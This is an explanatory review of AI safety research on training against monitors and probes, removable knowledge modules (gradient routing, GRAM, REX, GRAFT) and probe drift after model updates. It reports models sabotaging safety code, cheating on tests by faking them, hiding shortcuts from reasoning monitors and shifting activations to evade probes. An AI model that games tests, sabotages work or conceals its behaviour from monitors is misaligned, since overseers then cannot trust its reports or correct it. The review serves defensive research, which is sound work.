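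Training can have the same effect without containing bad advice or insecure code. In Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025), a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests later sabotaged safety research code in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. An innocent explanation also prevented the effect in the security class experiment.

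### When a monitor's score trains the model

A monitor that only reads a model's output is a separate component while the system runs. It loses that independence if developers use its score in training. Suppose a monitor with weights $\phi$ gives each answer $y$ a penalty $C_\phi(y)$, and training looks for the model weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y) - \lambda\, C_\phi(y)\big],$$

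where $R$ is the reward for doing the task and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the penalty. The best $\theta$ now depends on $\phi$. A different monitor would have produced a different model, and deleting the monitor afterwards doesn't undo its influence. The same training also rewards any answer that gets a low penalty, whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has only stopped showing signs of it.

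*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental example from Google, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

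During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this comparison includes only two runs.

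If the run began with 100 shortcuts, about 11 of them silent, and the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, it ended with 126, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A team that counted suspicious words would have reported a great improvement even though the model was cheating more. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

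OpenAI researchers had deliberately studied the same idea in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a monitor of the agents' reasoning to the reward can make them more capable and better aligned, as long as the optimisation is light.

### Training against probes

The same danger applies to probes, which are harder to check than words because activations are not readable. Some researchers argue that nobody should train a model against the tools used to inspect it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests that view by using probes as the only safety signal.

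The researchers began with two models that complied with harmful requests. One was a Llama 3 8B model whose refusal direction had already been removed, and the other was Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse. They also trained Qwen3 14B to be more honest. At each step, the model writes answers and a probe gives each token a score $z$, which is positive if the activations look harmful or dishonest. Training then adjusts a LoRA adapter to reduce

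$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \max(0,\; 1 + z_t) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens in the answers. A token with a score of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the sum, and one with a score of −1 or lower contributes nothing. The second term, the KL anchor, penalises the model for moving away from the base model's predictions on ordinary instructions. It encourages approximate preservation on the instructions in the sample.

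When the probe stayed fixed, training drove its part of the loss to zero, but the models remained harmful, with StrongREJECT scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adapter had moved the activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary without changing the behaviour. The other version updated the probe after every step, using the model's current activations on a fixed set of labelled examples, and harmfulness fell substantially. On a test of whether the model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them.

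The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models to test whether monitoring was still possible. The probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 on the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. A simple classifier could therefore still detect both properties after training.

The resulting behaviour was less satisfactory. A probe can mark an answer as harmful but can't specify a good one, and the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text. Answers stayed coherent after the honesty training. The models stayed useful after both kinds of training, partly because the researchers chose versions that kept at least 95% of the base model's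 average score on three tests.

This kind of safety was also hard to remove. "Abliteration", which deletes a model's refusal direction from its weights, raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76. For the models trained with updated probes, the score changed by between −0.03 and +0.07. This helps developers who publish their weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave out a separate filter. But the developer can't easily remove the safety training either once it is merged into the weights.

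The result is only partly reassuring for a team that runs a probe as a separate safety component. The evidence that monitoring still works comes from newly fitted probes, tested on examples from the same source as their training data. The fixed-probe experiments show that an old probe can keep giving low scores to a model that is still harmful, so the team would have to fit a new probe after such training and check it on the model's own answers. The researchers did not use attacks designed to deceive the probes, and they leave open whether the method would work under stronger optimisation. A cautious developer might train against some probes and keep others out of training, although an adapter that learns to evade one probe may also evade a similar one.

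## Models trained from the start with removable modules

Safety training is hard to undo cleanly because it changes weights that the model also uses for other things. Some researchers avoid this problem by deciding, before training starts, which weights will hold a particular kind of knowledge, such as virology. The developer can then delete those weights. Because these weights contain the dangerous capability, deleting them makes the model safer, whereas removing an outside filter makes it more dangerous.

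### Choosing which weights learn from which text

A developer who wants a model without advanced knowledge of virology can leave virology papers out of the training data, a method called data filtering. But if vaccine researchers need a version with that knowledge, the developer has to train a second model from the beginning.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model on all the data and using labels to decide which weights may learn from each piece of text. For each example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which each weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a chosen number, usually 0 or 1, before the update. Weights whose gradient is multiplied by 0 still help the model predict the text, but they don't learn from it.

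Suppose a layer's output is a core weight $c$, plus a module weight $m$ that is switched on only for virology. The right output is 2 for general text and 5 for virology. If general text can update only $c$ and virology text can update only $m$, training ends with $c$ = 2 and $m$ = 3. Deleting $m$ then reduces the output for virology to 2, as if the model had never been trained on virology text. If virology text can also update $c$, training might end with $c$ = 2.4 and $m$ = 2.6. Deleting $m$ would then leave an output of 2.4, which retains some of the effect of the virology text.

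### How GRAM trains its modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this idea into gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The work took place at the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons. GRAM keeps one large core MLP and adds a much smaller one for each restricted subject. The block's output is

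$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. With four modules, a model that has only virology switched on uses $m$ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). All the other weights in the network count as part of the core.

The label on each batch of training text determines which parts are on and which ones learn:

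```
for text, label in batches:
    if label == "general":
        active = [core]
        if random() < p_cr:
            active.append(choice(modules))
        learning = active
    else:
        active = [core, module[label]]
        learning = [module[label]]
        if random() < p_as:
            learning.append(core)
    train(text, active, learning)
```

The probability `p_as`, called auxiliary spread, controls how often the core learns from restricted text. A low value isolates the restricted knowledge better, but the core also learns less general science from the restricted papers. The probability `p_cr`, called core robustness, controls how often a random module is on while the model learns from general text. This trains the core to work both with and without modules.

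In the two main experiments, `p_as` was 0.3 and 0.5, so the general-purpose weights learned from a large share of the restricted batches. These weights are frozen on all restricted text only when `p_as` is 0, although Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes them as frozen whenever the model learns from such text.

After training, the developer switches a module off by setting its $m_i$ to 0 or deleting its weights. The module then cannot affect any answer, so a team could retrain or replace it without changing the behaviour of the remaining system at all. A module that is switched on acts on every input, even those unrelated to its subject, much like a LoRA adapter without a gate. The developer also has to choose the list of subjects early. If they later decide to restrict lock-picking, that knowledge will already be in the core.

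### Measuring performance in training time

Roland and colleagues evaluate their models by how well they predict text. The usual measure is the loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Differences in loss are hard to interpret because even a small improvement late in training takes a lot of computation, so the researchers convert the loss into a compute ratio.

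They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and fit a curve $L(s)$ to its loss after $s$ training steps. If another model ends with loss $\ell$ and the baseline ends with $\ell_B$, then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_B)}.$$

Here $L^{-1}(\ell)$ is the step at which the baseline reaches loss $\ell$. For example, suppose $L(s) = 10\,s^{-0.15}$ and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, ending with a loss of 2.51. Its loss at step 5,000 is 2.79, so a model that ends at 2.79 has a compute ratio of 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the model ends with a lower loss than the baseline.

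Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for everything the developer keeps and 0 for everything removed. In practice, it stays far above 0 even for subjects absent from a model's training data, because text on any subject is mostly ordinary language. In the example, a ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a loss of 2.61, so the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability than the baseline does. Researchers therefore compare a model that has had its module deleted with one that was never trained on the removed data.

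### Tests on stories and scientific papers

The smallest experiment used models with 26 million weights and 2 million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had a module, and the other 44 formed the core. In one test, the models continued a story in which a character hears a strange whirring sound before dawn. GRAM wrote about a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

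The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 stories from each removed topic to see how much it would recover. In the LoRA version, they trained a model on core stories only and then added a separate adapter for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further.

| Method | Core topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
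|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scored within 0.02 of data filtering on every measure. A little fine-tuning brought MaxEnt's performance on the removed topics almost back to the baseline's level, so MaxEnt had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removing it.

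Roland and colleagues also varied the two probabilities. Raising `p_as` improved everything, including performance on the topics that the developer wanted to remove:

| `p_as` | Core topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When `p_cr` was 0, the core's ratio was 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on, so switching on a module would have had a clear side effect on unrelated stories. When `p_cr` was between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 in both cases. When `p_cr` was 1, the core depended on having a module on, and its ratio fell to 0.79 with all of them off.

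A more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights. Their core data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for specialised or private code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The core data included general papers so that a model without the modules would still have learned the format of scientific papers, and any drop in performance would come from missing subject knowledge.

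GRAM again performed about as well as data filtering on the core, the retained subjects and the removed subjects. It also resisted recovery of the removed knowledge about as well when the researchers fine-tuned it on 512 passages from each removed subject. Loss increased mostly on specialised words. In a sentence about a herpes virus, "latency" and "viral" became harder to predict, while ordinary words hardly changed. A module can also be partly on. As the researchers raised a module's multiplier from 0 to 1, performance on its subject improved steadily and performance on the core stayed about the same. These results support the claim that performance is preserved on average, but the researchers did not compare individual answers.

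Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size, and the gap between retained and removed subjects widened as the models grew. Part of the reason may be that small models mainly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while large ones also learn facts that appear only in virology papers. But the ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and they acknowledge that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

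GRAM's result for retained virology was unexpectedly high at 5 billion weights, probably because the training code had changed. To save memory, developers often add up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. In the smaller models, this let gradients from general text dilute the updates to the modules. When the researchers fixed the problem in a model with 200 million weights, the ratio for retained subjects rose from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio for removed subjects stayed at about 0.7. The boundary between modules therefore depends on details of the training code as well as on the design.

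### Switching on several modules at once

The modules are independent only if a developer can combine them freely. Roland and colleagues tested this by comparing their 800-million-weight models with only virology on and with all four subjects on. GRAM performed equally well on virology in both settings, even though it had never been trained with more than one module on.

The same test of the LoRA version added the outputs of all four adapters together. Each adapter had worked well alone, but with all four on, performance fell in every category. A company using adapters would therefore have to test every combination it wanted to sell, or train a new adapter for each one. With GRAM, four modules give $2^4 = 16$ possible versions of the model. The composition test covered only the two extremes, so combinations of two or three modules may still behave unexpectedly.

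Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM does better, but it may be because separately trained adapters learn some of the same things. Suppose technical writing on any of the four subjects needs an output 3 higher than the core-only model gives. Each adapter learns to add 3, so together they add 12 instead of the 3 needed. In GRAM, the core learns from some of the restricted text, so it can learn the shared 3 and leave each module with only what is specific to its subject. The modules' architecture is probably not the reason. In a separate comparison, GRAM worked about equally well with LoRA adapters in place of its small MLPs, although that comparison did not test combinations of modules.

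In the story experiments, GRAM could keep retained and removed topics separate with up to 20 modules. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) treats each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as removable. Its model has a pool of 8,000 extra neurons in each layer, and an article's title determines which 100 of them are on when the model reads the article. Two articles may share a few neurons but almost never have the same set. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in neurons that are always on, and facts from only one article in that article's set.

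Switching off an article's set of neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article and left facts shared with other articles intact, much as retraining without the article did. This suits a publisher who wants one article removed better than it suits biosecurity, because the essential facts of virology appear in thousands of papers and would end up in the shared neurons. For biosecurity, the developer would have to label all of virology as a single source, which makes the task similar to GRAM's.

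### When labels are missing

Nobody can label billions of documents perfectly. Data filtering is sensitive to labelling mistakes because the model learns from every virology paper the filter misses, but gradient routing copes with them better. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues restricted only the token "California", so that it could train just one of the many numbers in the activations. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. The researchers call this effect absorption. Once some weights specialise in a subject, they help to predict unlabelled text about it, so the rest of the network has less to learn from that text.

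Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured absorption with selective gradient masking, the immediate predecessor of GRAM. It reserves a small part of an ordinary network, for example one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The rules for training depend on how certain the label is:

| Text | Reserved part | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
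| Clearly restricted | On | Reserved part only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | On | All |
| Clearly general | Off | All others |

The researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the reserved part to remove their knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. Afterwards, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

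They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, using labels from a real classifier. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the method removed more biology than data filtering did. The method slowed learning by the equivalent of wasting about 5% of the computation. Recovering the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU recovered it in 50 steps.

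The main difference between GRAM and selective gradient masking is that GRAM has several modules, so one training run produces many versions of the model instead of two. GRAM also lets the core learn from some of the labelled restricted text. To test it with missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from the data for a 400-million-weight model and let unlabelled text train the core and all the modules. GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both data filtering and LoRA adapters. Its core was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. However, the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a virology method described in a farming magazine. Absorption may not work as well for those documents.

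### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods have to be in place before training starts, so they can't help with a model that already exists. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models. In each layer of such a model, a learned router sends every token to a few of many small MLPs, known as experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models used in the paper, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token.

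REX adds eight new experts to every layer. They start as copies of the existing experts used more often for hazardous text than for general text, and REX weakens the originals. It then trains the model further on both kinds of text. Of the experts, hazardous text can update only the new ones, and general text only the old ones. Additional penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses RMU to disrupt the hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

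The table shows the results for biology on Qwen3.5. The hazard test has four choices per question, so guessing gives 25%.

| Version | Hazardous biology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| REX, new experts attached | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| REX, new experts deleted | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| New experts deleted, but no RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU on the original model | 41.6% | 81.8% |

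Adding the new experts back raises the hazard score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they contain knowledge that the rest of the model lacks. But deletion alone leaves the score at 62.9%, so the method depends heavily on the RMU cleanup. Jin and colleagues report that deletion lowers general knowledge by less than three points, but that figure compares two versions made with REX. The loss from the original model is 5.2 points.

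The loss is also very uneven. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline. On another model, Intern-S2, the REX version without its new experts scored 68.2% on those subjects, while a version treated only with RMU scored 85.8%. On all other subjects, the two versions scored within a point of each other. A medical student would notice this side effect, but it barely shows in the average. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its school mathematics score from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning recovered most of the loss.

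Jin and colleagues also gave the models 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training, with life-science material left out. Qwen3.5 treated with RMU alone, tuned separately as a rival method, rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on the hazard test, while the REX version rose from 32.4% to only 42.8%. But the researchers had reattached the new experts during this training to take up any hazardous knowledge, then deleted them again. People who download the public model don't have those experts, and when the researchers fine-tuned that version directly, its score rose to 63.0%. The 42.8% therefore applies only to training the developer does before release.

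### What one training run buys

A GRAM run uses about as much computation as training one ordinary model. Data filtering needs a separate run for each version, so five versions take five times as much computation, and all 16 combinations of four subjects would take 16 times as much. GRAM mainly increases storage. In the 800-million-weight model, the four modules add about 197 million weights, although each active module adds only about 6% to the number in use.

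With removable modules, a company could give a vaccine laboratory the virology module but not the cybersecurity module, or publish a model's weights without either. Someone who downloaded those weights could not switch the missing modules back on, but could still paste a virology textbook into the conversation. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to such attacks, as data filtering is, and recommend it as one layer of protection among several.

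Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM with instruction tuning, and they don't know whether it would strengthen or erode the separation. Results from Jin and colleagues suggest some erosion. Intern-S2's hazard score still rose from 29.6% to 55.0% when the new experts were attached during instruction training and deleted afterwards. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the evaluation used text prediction, not practical tasks. GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company is "not sure it ever will be."

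A better training method may not solve the problem of overlapping knowledge. Making a vaccine and making a biological weapon both require understanding how viruses enter cells. Storing that knowledge in the core leaves part of the dangerous capability in place after the module is removed, while storing it only in the module makes the public model worse at medicine.

### From knowledge to conduct

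Developers can label a paper as virology by its topic, but honesty and refusal are cross-cutting concerns, since a model can lie about a virus, a tax rule or a bread recipe. A model does not learn honesty from a separate collection of texts. Removable modules are also designed for taking things out of a model, whereas developers want honesty in everything it does. A more practical aim is to collect the *misconduct* in a removable module.

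In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this with reward hacking, where a model takes shortcuts to earn a reward. Penalizing reward hacking can teach a model to hide it, as in Google's training run, so they left the reward unchanged and used a monitor only to decide which weights to update.

GRAFT attaches two adapters to a frozen base model. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, only the "forget" adapter learns from it. Other attempts train both. In between, the "retain" adapter trains alone on related tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

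In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target value and submit both a solution and a program to test it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the fake tests. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped submitting fake tests but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it submitted fake tests in up to 38% of attempts while the forget adapter was attached. After the researchers deleted the adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When both adapters learned from everything, deleting one left a cheating rate of about 22%.

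One explanation is that training puts little pressure on a model to find other ways to cheat if it already earns its reward with fake tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked in some small experiments where the model used undetected tricks throughout training. The forget adapter may have absorbed those tricks too, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak.

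They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of programming tasks, half of which involved cheating, with labels on only a fifth of the cheating examples. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the resulting model never did, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. The removal is impressive, but the model's failure to follow the user's instruction may also be a side effect. Without the instruction to cheat, GRAFT had no clear advantage, and the version without routing solved more tasks. Each method had only one training run.

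GRAFT can also remove useful skills, because successful honest attempts train both adapters and the developer then deletes one. In two of six small test environments, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero without separate practice for the retain adapter. The monitors were simple rules, and the researchers chose tasks on which a penalty was known to fail. A team that replaces the monitor has to repeat the training to benefit from the new one, as it would with a monitor that sets a penalty.

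Dishonesty would be harder to isolate than fake tests. A monitor can check whether a program's test is genuine, but recognising a lie often requires knowing what the model believes. The core would also need to understand deception well enough to write a crime novel or warn a user about a scam. Refusal poses a different problem because the developer wants to keep it. A separate refusal module would have to recognise harmful requests on every subject, and anyone with the weights could delete it.

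Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. This suggests that different kinds of misconduct may share a source inside the model. If they do, labelling one kind might draw others into the removable module. Ward and colleagues found that their forget adapter sometimes carried over to other kinds of cheating in other environments. But the shared source may also affect behaviour that users want, such as playing a villain in a story, and deleting the source would remove that behaviour too.

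## Changing the base model under an unchanged safety component

The cases so far change the safety component and keep the base model the same. In practice, companies also fine-tune the base model, compress it to save memory and replace it with newer versions, and a filter or probe from last year may still be running beside it.

### An interface without a specification

A linear probe computes a score from the base model's activations $h$ and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold $T$:

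$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \text{alarm if } s \ge T.$$

The probe's developers control $w$, $b$ and $T$, but the base model supplies $h$, and nobody guarantees that $h$ will stay the same between models. If the new model has wider layers, $h$ is longer and the program stops with an error. If the length is unchanged, the probe keeps producing scores, with no warning that $h$ may have changed in other ways.

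An update to the base model can shift the probe's scores, move the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, or remove the information that distinguishes them. Suppose a layer has two activations, each with a standard deviation of 1. The probe's score is the first activation, and the threshold is 2.33.

| | Typical harmless prompt | Typical harmful prompt | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUC of old probe | AUC of a newly fitted probe |
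|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Scores shifted | (0.5, 0) | (3.5, 0) | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Direction moved | (0, 0) | (1, 2.83) | 1.0% | 9% | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Information lost | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0% | 9% | 0.76 | 0.76 |

When the scores shift, the AUC stays the same because all scores, harmful and harmless, rise by 0.5. But the false positive rate changes. The harmless scores originally followed a standard normal distribution, so 1% of them exceeded the threshold of 2.33. After the shift, 3.4% do. For an agent that the probe checks at each of 50 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 39% to 82%. Recalibrating the threshold to 2.83 is enough to restore the original rates.

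If the direction has moved, changing the probe's threshold doesn't help, and the developer has to refit the probe so that it also uses the second activation. If the information is gone, refitting fails too, and the developer has to redesign the monitor, for example to read other layers or the finished text. The old probe gives the same scores in both cases, so the developer has to fit a new one to find out which has happened.

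### Which updates make probes stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests mixed with safe ones that sound similar. Duan trained probes at six layers, five times each, then applied twelve kinds of update to the models, which gave 2,520 comparisons. Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. The rest were LoRA adapters, the same adapters merged into the weights, and QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantized model.

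| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, and it seems to keep the activations nearly the same too. Merging an adapter made no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the software applies it.

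The type of probe mattered as much as the type of update. The drop was at least 0.05 for 57% of the probes for personal information, 36% of those for harmful requests, 21% of those for high-stakes situations and 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Fine-tuning the models to refuse did little damage to this last group, even though it trained the behaviour these probes concern.

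The losses were larger at strict thresholds. The median probe for harmful requests lost only 0.024 in AUC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful requests caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

In most cases the information had survived. New probes that Duan fitted to the updated models in 42 cases recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Training the model against the probe itself is a separate danger, which Wehner and Fritz (2025) warn about in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*.

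### Rotated directions that still work

In another experiment, a much larger update did less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models with 7 to 32 billion weights, before they were trained to chat, and then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. The successors were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples that a stronger model had helped to produce.

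Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each model and found that it had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. On a second set of prompts that the probes were not trained on, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

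A probe's score depends only on the part of $h$ that lies along $w$, so rotation need not hurt it. Suppose typical harmless and harmful prompts start at (0, 0) and (3, 0), and the update moves the harmful one to (3, 1.73). The direction between them rotates by 30°, but a probe that reads only the first number gives the same scores as before. If the distance between the groups stayed at 3, the harmful prompt would move to (2.6, 1.5), and the probe would keep $\cos 30°$, or 87%, of the separation. Even that loss is modest, since the old probe would reach an AUC of about 0.89 where a new one would reach 0.92. In the distilled models, the old probes did better than the cosine formula predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation.

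The size of the rotation was therefore a poor predictor of whether a probe still worked. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

The task may partly explain why Duan found so many stale probes after much lighter fine-tuning, since Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that ordinary probes on XSTest lost 0.05 to 0.10 in AUC after fine-tuning on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The choice of layer probably matters too. Duan's figures and those of Bakker and Louizos cover six fixed layers, whether or not probes worked well there, while Tsatsos used the layer that worked best on the original model.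 Duan also found that the worst failures were concentrated in particular layers.

### The same ranking with the wrong threshold

AUC depends only on how scores rank against each other, but a deployed probe compares each score with a threshold $T$. Shire and Kim (2026) examined that threshold in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, chose the best layer, and set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts would raise an alarm. Then they replaced the model and kept everything else the same. They tested 16 updates between publicly available models, two of them also on a second dataset, giving 18 cases.

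The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria. The table shows some of the cases.

| Update | False alarms, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
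| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat model | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat model | × 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B chat model, further preference training | × 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratios in the table differ slightly from the ratio of those two rates because they are averages over many ways of splitting the prompts. Users with harmless questions that sound dangerous would have noticed the increase most. At one middle layer, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that raised an alarm rose from 5% to 48%.

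The last row is more worrying. The false alarms almost disappeared, which a company might take for an improvement, but the probe now missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts. It was the only case of its kind, so it is little evidence of how common such failures are.

Eight of the nine cases in the first half of the study failed, but only three of nine in the second. The first half consisted mostly of base models turned into chat models, and the second mostly of updates to models that could already chat. Shire and Kim caution against attributing the difference to the kind of update, because they also formatted the prompts differently in the two halves. Formatting alone can cause failures. For example, the update from the Llama 3 to the Llama 3.1 chat model adds a standard block of text before the user's message, which would change the activations even if the weights stayed the same.

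Two numbers explain most of the drift. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same quantities afterwards. Shire and Kim replaced each old score $s$ with

$$\tilde s = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

and counted how many of the results reached the threshold. In the second half of the study this matched the actual change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests, which covered several layers. Among the 22 tests where the rate had clearly moved, it succeeded in 17. The spread matters as well as the mean. In the worked example, a shift of 0.5 raises false alarms to 3.4%, but if the standard deviation also grows from 1 to 1.25, they reach 7.2%.

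Safety training on the base model can make this problem worse. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on ordinary instructions and, separately, on safety data. At the worst layer, the ordinary training left the false-alarm rate at 1.6 times its target, while training on one set of safety data left it at 21 times. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. A company that improves its model's refusals without changing the probe could therefore start blocking far more harmless requests.

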